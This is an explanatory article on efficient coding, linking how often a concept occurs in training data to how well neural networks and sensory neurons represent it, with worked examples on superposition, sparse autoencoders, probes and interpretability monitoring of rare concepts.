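# Efficient coding and how training data frequency shapes what neural networks represent

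## Features, frequency and two meanings of "represented"

Efficient coding is the theory that a system with limited resources should devote them to the inputs it receives most often. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed it for the senses in 1961. Similarly, how well an artificial neural network (the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers) represents a concept seems to depend in part on how often the concept occurs in its training data.

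This matters for AI safety because some of the concepts that safety researchers care about most, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, are rare in ordinary text. If networks devote their resources to what is common, they may represent these rare concepts badly, and so may be less able to help someone misuse them. But a network may also represent such a concept well while the people inspecting the network fail to find it. Both situations get described as the concept being "poorly represented", but they call for opposite responses.

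### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of d dimensions. A language model has such a vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer, and researchers can examine these vectors to learn what the network has extracted from a text.

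A feature is a property of the input that the activations may carry, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Most research on the inside of networks assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general idea as a sum. If features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and have the directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation vector is

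x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Reading a feature then means measuring how far the vector extends along that feature's direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of different cats, which all score high on features such as furriness and pointy ears, so their vectors end up in the same region.

The assumption does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Even the "king" and "queen" result depends on the test. One popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Researchers still usually start with directions, and the standard inspection tools rely on them.

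A layer also has far fewer dimensions than there are things to represent. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, into a few thousand dimensions at most. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which is the false signal that the readout for one feature picks up from the others.

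### Frequency times importance

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower an average loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicted the next token, and can be expressed in bits. The loss is one bit if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if it gave that token a probability of 1/1,024.

Frequency matters because training minimizes the average loss over the data. Suppose a missing feature raises the loss by a fixed amount, called its importance, each time it occurs. Leaving the feature out then raises the average loss by roughly its importance times its frequency, the share of the data in which it occurs. This product therefore roughly determines how strongly training favors using the network's resources to represent the feature. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) base a theory of learning on this calculation in *The Quantization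 Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, a skill that applies to a fraction p of the samples and lowers their loss from b to a reduces the average loss by p(b − a).

The literature often conflates a feature's frequency with its importance. In the toy model that Liu and colleagues study, every feature counts equally each time it occurs, so ranking features by frequency also ranks them by importance to the network. Elhage and colleagues give each feature a separate importance weight. Their example is a floppy-ear detector, which is very important to an image classifier whose main task includes telling dog breeds apart. The distinction is essential for rare and dangerous concepts, because one might hope that their high importance makes up for their low frequency.

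A hypothetical example shows how important a rare feature must be to offset its rarity. Suppose British spelling is relevant to one token in a hundred, and a model without a feature for it has 0.01 bit more loss on each of those tokens. Representing British spelling then reduces the average loss by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 bit per token. Suppose also that a chemical needed for a nerve agent comes up once in ten million tokens, and that lacking a feature for it adds ten bits of loss each time. Representing the chemical reduces the average loss by 0.000001 bit per token, a hundred times less. For the two benefits to be equal, lacking the chemical feature would have to add 1,000 bits per occurrence. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 15.6 bits, so the missing feature would have to ruin the prediction of more than sixty tokens each time the chemical came up. Importance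 can vary a lot, especially for a concept that shapes a whole passage, but frequency varies by many more orders of magnitude.

Importance in this sense is also unrelated to harm. An ordinary language-modelling loss penalises an unexpected word in a weapons manual as much as an equally unexpected word in a recipe.

The product is an approximation. It works well when each prediction depends on a single feature, but Michaud and colleagues found that this is unusual in real language models. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to the same prediction.

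### The long tail

Frequencies in language are extremely uneven. The standard description is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, under which the frequency of the nth most common word in a large body of text is roughly proportional to 1/n. According to *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), this pattern appears in almost all languages. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" accounts for nearly 7% of all words and "of", the second most common, for slightly over 3.5%.

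It is less certain that concepts follow the same law as words. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that the frequencies with which a language model uses its skills follow a power law. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) speculate that Zipf's law may explain their results. They note that the millionth feature would then stand for a concept ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

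If a million concepts obey the 1/n rule exactly, with one concept to each token, the most common concept takes about 7% of the tokens and the top thousand take 52%. The rarest 900,000 together take 16%. Learning the whole tail would therefore lower the average loss considerably, but learning any single concept in it, including a dangerous one, would lower it by almost nothing.

The millionth concept on this list occurs once in about 14 million tokens. The Pythia models, a family of open language models that Michaud and colleagues examined, were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so the concept would appear about 21,000 times in their training data. A concept can therefore make up a tiny share of the data and still appear many times. Its share affects how it competes with other concepts for limited space, while the number of times it appears affects how much evidence about it the data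 contain.

If anything, the 1/n rule overestimates how often rare words occur. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes an analysis of the Gutenberg corpus, a large collection of books, in which frequency falls more steeply beyond the common words, with an exponent larger than two. Among these rarer words, a word ten times further down the ranking is over a hundred times rarer.

### Fidelity and detectability

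A concept may be "represented" in the sense that the activations carry it, or in the sense that somebody's instrument finds it there.

Fidelity is how accurately the best available decoder can recover a feature's value from the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a given decoder does this as one minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. Dividing by the variance matters for rare features. If a concept is present in one input in a million, a decoder that always answers "absent" is right 99.9999% of the time but scores about zero.

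Detectability is how well a particular tool, trained on particular data, finds the feature. Two kinds of tool dominate the field.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a concept is present. The researcher names the concept in advance and trains the probe on labelled examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions called latents. It reconstructs each activation vector from the few latents active on it. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent to try to work out what it stands for. The largest SAE in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

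The same study shows that searching an SAE for a single latent can miss information the network has. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the boroughs of London, it named all of them, and for many it could name tens of individual streets. Yet in the largest SAE, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The SAE covered only one layer, halfway through the model, and combinations of broader latents may still carry the information about the rest, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

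A tool can fail because researchers have misdescribed the feature they are looking for, not only because the feature is rare. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black stones against white ones in its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The stones were equally common in both cases, but the researchers had started with the wrong description of the feature. A low detection score therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the concept or that frequency caused the failure.

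High probe scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random weights, so it can succeed on a property that the network never uses. Showing that the network uses a property requires changing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes.

### Where a concept can be rare

The most obvious place for a concept to be rare is the network's own training data. Training then puts less pressure on the network to devote capacity to the concept, so the network may represent it less accurately. A better tool for reading the activations can't recover information they don't contain.

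A concept can also be rare in the data used to train the tool, which only makes it harder to detect. With SAEs, this is hard to distinguish from the effect of rarity in the model's own training data. Templeton and colleagues found latents for common concepts far more reliably than for rare ones, but they had trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to the model's training data, and they say it is unclear which of the two frequencies was responsible. Other work gives some reason to think the SAEs are at fault. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in particular domains, because ordinary SAEs represent rare concepts poorly. Shi and colleagues also review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, an early language model. SAEs trained on sentences from one grammatical task came close to a hand-built reference dictionary in tests on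 that task, while SAEs trained on general text, using the same network, did worse on every test. The comparison is not quite fair, since the general SAEs received less tuning. Probes give researchers more control, because half the examples in a labelled training set can be positive however rare the concept is elsewhere.

Finally, the concept may be rare among the inputs that a monitor has to sort in deployment. Most of the monitor's alarms can then be false, even when fidelity is perfect and the tool is good. Suppose a monitor catches every real case and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. If one input in a million is a real case, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real case it catches. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one in a million.

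These frequencies need not agree for what looks like the same concept. Lying is a common subject in novels and news reports, so it appears often in a language model's training data, but the model may rarely lie to its users. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against reading too much into them because a model can have knowledge about lies, or even be capable of lying, without lying in the real world.

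## Efficient coding in the brain

Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a viewer who knows the brightness of some points can predict that of many others. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1954 that this kind of redundancy helps explain many facts about perception. Barlow (1961) applied the idea to nerve cells in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*. He hypothesized that nerve cells relaying signals from the sense organs recode those signals to remove redundancy while losing little information.

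### Cheap codes for common messages

In information theory, a message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so a rare message carries more information than a common one. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. For simplicity, Barlow assumed that nerve fibres have no noise and either fire an impulse or stay silent in each short interval. A relay can then reduce redundancy by using the fewest impulses for its most common inputs.

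Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. With some hypothetical frequencies, the best code looks like this:

| Input | How often | Impulses in | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Both fire | 6% | 2 | 1 |
| Only A fires | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| Only B fires | 1% | 1 | 2 |

The average falls from 0.16 impulses per interval to 0.11. The relay loses no information, because each input still has its own output.

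The rarest input now takes twice as many impulses as before, but the code still represents it accurately. In Barlow's original theory, an input's frequency therefore determines how many impulses it takes, but not how accurately it is represented. Rare inputs lose accuracy only if neurons are noisy or have a limited number of distinguishable responses, and later versions of the theory added these limits.

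Barlow expected animals to neglect rare inputs at a later stage, when they have to learn which sensory patterns go with rewards and punishments. The number of possible patterns is astronomical, but under an efficient code, those that need many impulses hardly ever occur, so an animal can save effort by not learning to tell them apart.

### One neuron with a limited range

Many neuroscientists regard *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) as the first experimental confirmation of Barlow's theory. Laughlin studied the large monopolar cell in the blowfly's visual system, which signals contrast through a graded voltage with a limited range. If the cell has a fixed number of distinguishable response levels and no noise, it transmits the most information when it uses every level equally often. To do this, its response curve must follow the cumulative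 distribution of contrasts in the fly's surroundings, so a contrast that exceeds 70% of them should produce 70% of the maximum response.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects rare values. Suppose a cell has four response levels and has to signal brightness on a scale from 0 to 80. Brightness falls between 0 and 20 10% of the time, between 20 and 40 40% of the time, between 40 and 60 40% of the time, and between 60 and 80 10% of the time. If the cell divides the scale into four equal steps, it uses the two middle levels far more than the outer two and transmits 1.72 bits. To use all four levels equally, it has to put the boundaries at 27.5, 40 and 52.5, and it then transmits 2 bits, the most that four levels allow. The middle steps shrink from 20 units to 12.5 and the outer ones grow to 27.5, so the cell distinguishes common brightnesses more finely and rare ones more coarsely.

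But more information doesn't always mean smaller errors. If an observer sees the cell's response level and guesses the average brightness that produces it, the mean squared error is about 33 when the levels divide the brightness range into equal steps. When the levels are used equally often, the error rises to about 37, because the large errors at the extremes outweigh the gain in the middle. Which code is better depends on whether the goal is to maximise information or minimise squared error.

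Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes, recorded the cell's responses to sudden changes in contrast, and found that the response curve closely resembled the cumulative distribution of those contrasts. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed the data and found that another objective fits better than information maximisation, which Laughlin's result had seemed to support for decades. They computed the best response curve when the penalty is the size of the error raised to various powers. A power of 2 gives squared error, and as the power approaches zero the best curve approaches the information-maximising one. A power of 1/2 fitted best, with a typical deviation of 0.015 from the ten measured points, compared with 0.051 for information maximisation.

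Some improvement was expected because Park and Pillow picked the best power from a list after seeing the data. But their account also explains why the cell gives middling responses more often than extreme ones, which it would not do if it maximised information. They also cite Schaffner and colleagues, who derived the same curve by finding the code that would earn an animal the most reward in repeated choices between two options. The result, however, depends on the scale used for contrast.

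### Sparse coding

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a related principle, sparse coding, to explain which patterns visual neurons respond to. They trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The model learned short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to those that excite "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. According to *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, researchers have also derived the properties of the more elaborate "complex cells" from the statistics of natural scenes. Sparse autoencoders are likewise trained to reconstruct a neural network's activations accurately from a few active patterns. Sparse coding helps explain which features a code contains, but it does not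 alone determine how precisely the code should represent a rare feature.

### Dividing neurons among stimuli

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, worked out how a population of neurons should divide its resources between common and rare stimuli. The stimulus is a single number s, such as the angle of an edge, and p(s) describes how often each value occurs. Each of the N neurons fires most at one value of s and less at values further away. The nth neuron's tuning curve, hₙ(s), gives its average firing for each stimulus. The actual number of spikes varies randomly around this average, with a variance equal to the average (a Poisson distribution). The population as a whole can fire at most R spikes per second on average.

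To measure precision, the theory uses Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probabilities of the neurons' responses change as the stimulus changes. Formally, it is the average of −∂² log P(r|s)/∂s², where P(r|s) is the probability of the responses r to stimulus s. For independent neurons of this kind it becomes

I(s) = Σ hₙ′(s)² / hₙ(s)

where hₙ′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. A steep slope helps because a small change in the stimulus then changes the firing a lot, while a high average hurts because it brings more noise. Suppose a neuron fires 25 spikes on average, and its average changes by 5 spikes per degree of rotation. Its Fisher information is 5²/25 = 1, so no unbiased estimate of the angle from its response can have a standard deviation below 1 degree. Four such neurons have a Fisher information of 4, which lowers the limit to half a degree. In general, the smallest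 difference that an observer can reliably detect, called the discrimination threshold, is at best proportional to 1/√I(s).

Ganguli and Simoncelli start from identical, evenly spaced tuning curves and stretch or squeeze the scale so that some regions contain more neurons than others. The density of neurons near s is d(s), and the curves are narrower where the density is higher. A second function, the gain g(s), sets how strongly the neurons fire. Fisher information is approximately proportional to d(s)²g(s). The density is squared because doubling it halves the width of each curve, which doubles the slopes, and the formula for Fisher information squares the slopes.

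The remaining problem is to choose the densities d and the gains g. The densities must add up to N neurons, and the gains, weighted by how often each stimulus occurs, must add up to R spikes.

To transmit as much information as possible, the population should maximise the average of log(d²g), which is 2 log d + log g. The benefit of adding neurons near s is then proportional to p(s)/d(s). At the optimum this benefit is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving neurons would help, so the density d(s) must be proportional to p(s). The benefit of raising the gain g(s) is proportional to p(s)/g(s), but raising it also uses extra spikes in proportion to p(s), because the neurons fire at the higher rate only when the stimulus occurs. The two factors of p(s) cancel, so the best gain is constant.

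If the aim is instead to minimise the average squared error, the population should minimise the average of 1/(d²g). The same reasoning gives a density proportional to the square root of p(s) and a gain proportional to one over that square root. Neurons for rare stimuli should therefore fire more strongly, which costs little because those stimuli seldom occur. The two solutions compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

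| | Maximise information | Minimise squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Density of neurons | p | √p |
| Gain | constant | 1/√p |
| Fisher information | p² | √p |
| Discrimination threshold | 1/p | 1/p^(1/4) |
| Threshold when the stimulus is 100 times rarer | 100 times higher | about 3.2 times higher |

Both objectives give rare stimuli less precision, but by different amounts. If a stimulus is 100 times rarer, the density of neurons falls 100-fold under one objective and 10-fold under the other. Precision depends even less on frequency if the objective penalises large errors more heavily. If the penalty grows with the sixth power of the threshold, a stimulus 100 times rarer has a threshold only about 1.6 times higher. To predict how badly an efficient system represents something rare, one therefore has to know what it optimises.

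The same calculation can account for importance by giving each stimulus a weight w(s) for how much precision about it matters. In the information-maximising version, the density of neurons is then proportional to p(s)w(s), or frequency times importance, and the gain is proportional to w(s) alone. A rare stimulus can therefore get as many neurons as a common one if its weight is high enough.

The exponents may not hold for extremely rare stimuli. Park and Pillow point out that Fisher information can be a poor guide to performance when neurons fire few spikes or noise is high. The theory also covers only one stimulus variable at a time, and it assumes that the optimal population is a stretched version of an evenly spaced one. Without this assumption, the problem has no unique solution.

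### Testing the population theory

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, tested the information-maximising solution on five attributes: the frequency of sounds, how fast sounds fluctuate, the orientation of edges, the fineness of visual patterns, and visual speed. They estimated how often different values occur from large collections of photographs and sound recordings. They compared the solution's predictions with published neural recordings from cats and monkeys, including 553 auditory nerve fibres and 538 neurons in the primary visual cortex, and with human discrimination thresholds.

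As predicted, neurons had narrower tuning curves, and people had lower thresholds, for the values that occur most often. For the four attributes with data on tuning width, the theory accounted for between 40% and 69% of the variation among neurons. The best-fitting power law, with two more adjustable parameters, did only slightly better. Most of the remaining variation was scatter between individual neurons, which no smooth curve could capture. The alternative theory, in which neurons minimise discrimination error, fitted the data much worse.

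Nobody knows the values of N and R for these populations, so Ganguli and Simoncelli rescaled each predicted curve to fit its data and tested only the shapes. For visual speed, they couldn't easily measure how often each speed occurs, so they inferred the frequencies from people's thresholds. The speed results therefore test whether thresholds and neurons agree, but provide no independent evidence that either reflects how often speeds occur in the environment.

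### Horizontal and vertical edges

The best-known example is the orientation of edges. Photographs of natural and built scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones. People are also better at telling apart orientations close to horizontal or vertical than oblique ones. Psychologists call this the oblique effect.

In an experiment at New York University, five people looked at two arrays of small striped patches and judged whether the right-hand array was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise relative to the left. In some arrays all the patches had the same angle, while in others the angles were scattered, with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. When neither array was scattered, people did best near horizontal and vertical. When only one was scattered, they saw it as up to 12 degrees closer to horizontal or vertical than it was. The researchers then calculated what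 expectations about orientation would produce these errors. These expectations closely matched the distribution of edge orientations in photographs. A model that assigned equal probability to all orientations did not reproduce the errors.

*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* estimated Fisher information about orientation from people's judgements and from activity in their early visual cortex. Both estimates roughly matched how often edges of each orientation appear in photographs. Mice in *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning reveals improved visual perception* also discriminated horizontal and vertical gratings better than oblique ones, and earlier imaging studies had found disproportionately many neurons tuned to horizontal and vertical in the mouse visual cortex. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations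 in the human visual system* notes that artificial networks trained on naturalistic films have similar biases.

These findings are correlations, and other differences between oblique and upright edges could in principle explain them. Evidence that experience causes the tuning comes from classic experiments, described in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, in which kittens grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens later behaved as if blind to the orientation they had not seen, and their neurons were disproportionately tuned to the one they had. The neural bias persisted even after years of normal vision. The experiments do not show that the resulting allocation is optimal, because neurons might simply come to respond to whatever drives them often, without the allocation following any of the formulas above.

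### Textures in rats and humans

Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues (2021) tested more complex features in *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*. They trained 42 rats to tell structured black-and-white textures from random ones. The rats reported their choice by licking one of two ports, with juice as the reward. One group learned textures that were brighter than average. Another learned "two-point" textures, in which horizontally neighbouring pixels match more often than chance, producing stripes. The other groups learned either "three-point" textures, which contain L-shaped patches, or "four-point" textures, which contain rectangular blocks. The experimenters then varied the strength of the pattern to measure each rat's sensitivity.

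Leaving aside brightness, which served as a check on the method, the rats were most sensitive to two-point patterns, then four-point, then three-point. The amount that each pattern's strength varies across natural images follows the same order, as does human sensitivity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the rats' sensitivities scored 0.986 against the natural images and 0.990 against the human results.

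The scores overstate the strength of the evidence, because three patterns have only six possible orders, so a matching order would come up by chance one time in six. The p-values were 0.07 for the match with natural images and 0.05 for the match with humans. The order itself is better supported, because it also held within individual animals. Even rats that had trained extensively on three-point textures did better on four-point ones when they switched. The earlier human study, *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, is stronger evidence for the theory, because it predicted dozens of measurements of human sensitivity with a single adjustable scale factor.

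Both studies base their predictions on how much a pattern varies from image to image, not on how often it occurs. If a feature is either present or absent, its variance is f(1 − f), where f is the share of inputs in which it is present. For rare features, the variance is almost equal to f, so the distinction hardly matters. But a feature present in 99% of inputs varies only as much as one present in 1%, so observing it provides little information even though it is frequent.

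The texture studies also show how much the predictions depend on which resource is scarce. If the main limit is that the brain gets only a small, noisy sample of each scene, it should devote more resources to the most variable features, since they reveal most about the scene. If the main limit is the capacity of the output, as in the optic nerve, the code should instead turn down the most variable features, which would otherwise take up most of the available range. Researchers call this whitening. *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2* explains that the human results favour the first kind of limit because the second would have predicted the reverse. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers identified the constraint from the same data that the theory was supposed to explain. If the results had been reversed, efficient coding with an output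 limit could have explained them too.

### What the brain might be optimising

Barlow recognised that some rare stimuli matter a great deal to an animal. Alongside redundancy reduction, he proposed that sensory relays detect "passwords", stimuli with special significance for the animal. A frog turns towards a small moving object and snaps at it, but may dive for cover when a large one moves overhead. Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that respond vigorously to the kinds of object that frogs hunt. A relay that detects passwords discards most of the incoming information and keeps a few signals that may be quite rare. Barlow considered this hypothesis compatible with redundancy reduction.

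More recent theories include behavioural relevance in the objective. *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference* (Młynarski and Hermundstad, 2018) derives codes that balance the resources needed for precise signals against errors in inferring what matters for behaviour. These optimal codes tend to become more precise just after the environment changes and less precise once the inputs are predictable. Such a system could devote extra resources to an unusual event if it detects the change and adjusts quickly.

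Park and Pillow found a possible example of this in a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. The penalty that best fitted its responses raised errors to the power 5.75, or 8.5 if they assumed that extreme motion is more common. Such high powers penalize large errors heavily, so the best code devotes more resources to rare, extreme stimuli. The neuron may be adapted to sudden movements, for which a large error could be disastrous. But Park and Pillow present this as one interpretation of a curve fit to a single recording, and the estimated power depends on what they assume about the environment.

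The classic theory also leaves out the energy that neurons use to fire. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, review evidence that neural codes reflect this energy use. Once theorists include it, a neuron should use low firing rates more often than high ones, rather than using all its response levels equally as in the standard account of Laughlin's fly. In Koren and Panzeri's own simulations, networks that minimised both error and energy use had about as much variability from trial to trial as real cortical neurons, while networks that minimised error alone were too regular.

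Koren and Panzeri also discuss how neurons in the cortex often fire in a correlated way that reduces the information they carry together. If the cortex only maximised information, one would expect it to avoid such correlations. Yet in recordings from mice making perceptual decisions, the correlations were stronger on trials where the mouse chose correctly. A possible explanation is that the neurons receiving these signals respond best to spikes that arrive together, so correlated firing passes on more information even though it carries less.

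Even without correlations, the code that carries the most information isn't always the most useful. Park and Pillow compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The first can always rule out two options but has to guess between the other two, which amounts to 1 bit of information per question and a score of 50%. The second picks the right answer 80% of the time but, when wrong, has no idea which of the other options is right. This amounts to only 0.96 bits per question, despite the higher score.

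This is a particular problem beyond the early sensory areas, where the brain has to choose actions as well as describe the world. Ganguli and Simoncelli note that coding efficiency seems unlikely to explain later stages, such as those that produce actions. Their evidence comes mostly from early and intermediate stages of hearing and vision, and it can't simply be extended to abstract concepts.

One response is to make the objective an explicit part of the theory. In Park and Pillow's framework, the researcher specifies how often stimuli occur, how neurons encode them, which resource is limited and how large the penalty is for each kind of error. Maximising information is one possible objective among many. However, as they acknowledge, several combinations of constraint and penalty can explain the same neuron equally well, so a good fit doesn't establish that the brain is optimising what the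 researcher assumed. Independent measurements of the brain's energy use, or of how much different mistakes harm an animal, would narrow the possibilities. Artificial networks are easier to study in this respect, because their designers choose the number of dimensions and the training loss. But the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't determine how precisely the network represents any particular feature internally.

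## What limited width does to rare features

A layer's width is the number of dimensions in its activations. When features outnumber dimensions, training can leave some features out or let their directions overlap. What happens to a rare feature depends partly on how little the network loses without it, and partly on how much keeping it would interfere with other features, which can be surprisingly little.

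### Reverse water-filling

Information theory has a standard solution to a similar problem, called reverse water-filling. A code has a limited number of bits to describe several independent signals, and should make the total squared error as small as possible. If each signal follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the best code sets a threshold θ, which is lower when more bits are available. A signal whose variance σ² is above the threshold gets

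½ log₂(σ²/θ)

bits. A signal below the threshold gets none, and the code reports only its average value.

Suppose θ is 0.005 and the signals are three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). A feature with frequency p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the results are:

| Frequency | Variance | Bits under the Gaussian formula | Bits needed for a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
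| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 |

The code given by the Gaussian formula uses 2.6 bits but omits the rarest feature entirely. An ideal code could record all three features perfectly with about 0.56 bits per input, averaged over many inputs.

The Gaussian assumption is misleading because a Gaussian signal takes a new value every time, whereas a rare feature is nearly always absent, and recording its absence takes very few bits. Among signals with the same variance, Gaussian ones need the most bits for a given squared error. The formula therefore overestimates how many bits rare features need, and a real network may not have the sharp cut-off that the formula predicts.

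Limited width forces the directions of features to overlap, so the harm from keeping a feature depends on the interference this overlap causes. Width isn't a simple limit on bits. Shi and colleagues point out that even one dimension could carry any number of messages if its value were infinitely precise.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a small model to study this trade-off. It compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

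h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns, w₁ to wₙ, are the features' directions. The model reads each feature back along its own direction, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between y and x.

For a single feature i, the output is

yᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The part containing xᵢ is the signal, and the sum is the interference. ReLU removes interference when it is negative. A negative bias also removes small amounts of positive interference, but it weakens the signal too.

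A layer with only one dimension can represent two independent features, each present with probability p, by giving them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The model then reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is present, h is 1 and the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If neither is present, both outputs are correctly 0. The model fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both outputs are 0.

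Both features are present with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p². If the model instead used the whole dimension for one feature and always output 0 for the other, the error would be p. For features present in 1% of inputs, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the model outputs the missing feature's average value instead of 0.

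In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) extend this argument to layers of any width. They start with a model that represents one feature per dimension, then add a feature pointing opposite an existing one. Representing the new feature reduces the loss by order p, while collisions between the two features increase it by order p². So if features are independent and rare enough, a model without superposition can always improve by adding another feature.

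### Sharing with a common feature

Sharing a dimension affects a rare feature more than a common one. Suppose the common feature is present in 10% of inputs and the rare one in 0.1%, and they share a dimension as before. The model misses the rare feature whenever the common one is also present, which is 10% of the time the rare feature occurs. It misses the common feature in only 0.1% of its occurrences. The fidelity score is therefore about 0.90 for the rare feature and about 0.999 for the common one.

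Importance can change this arrangement. Let the common feature have an importance of 1, so that an error in it counts once, and vary the importance of the rare one. The average loss under each arrangement is then:

| Importance of the rare feature | Common feature only | Rare feature only | Shared dimension | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.000105 | Common only |
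| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | Shared |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2001 | Rare only |

In this example, the best model leaves out the rare feature only if its importance is below about 1/9. This limit doesn't depend on how rare the feature is, because both the benefit of including it and the number of collisions are proportional to its frequency. The rare feature gets the dimension to itself only when its importance reaches about 1,000, so a moderately important rare feature will probably have to share it.

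Trained models show the same three outcomes. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency and importance of features and found that training gave some features their own dimension, made others share dimensions, and dropped the rest.

### Capacity

With many features, it helps to measure how much of the layer each one gets. Shi and colleagues review a formula from Scherlis and colleagues, who define the capacity of feature i as

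Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, meaning that it has a whole dimension to itself. Two features pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. Three features spread evenly around a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have 2/3 each. The capacities can't add up to more than m, so the features compete for them.

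Scherlis and colleagues work out the best way to allocate capacity in a variant of the toy model with a simpler, quadratic loss. At the optimum, a little extra capacity reduces the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions, which is the principle Ganguli and Simoncelli applied to neurons. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount once it had one, and it gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

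In their calculation, whether sharing is worthwhile depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's variation comes from occasional extreme values. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian variable, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature present in 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 98, so it is well suited to sharing.

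A model can still recover a feature accurately when the feature has low capacity. Two features that share one dimension have a capacity of only 1/2 each, but if both are rare, the model recovers them almost perfectly.

### How the decoder changes the result

This near-perfect recovery depends on the ReLU. For two features that are each present in 1% of inputs and share one dimension, the ReLU decoder scores about 0.99. The best linear decoder, which can only multiply h by one constant and add another, scores exactly 0.5 because half the variation in h comes from the other feature and a linear formula can't remove it. Making the features rarer brings the ReLU score closer to 1 but leaves the linear score at 0.5.

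Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent. But the limit of 0.5 in this example applies to estimating a feature's value with a linear formula, so the example gives no reason to distrust probes that only classify. A probe that classified x₁ as present whenever h is above 1/2 would do about as well as the ReLU decoder.

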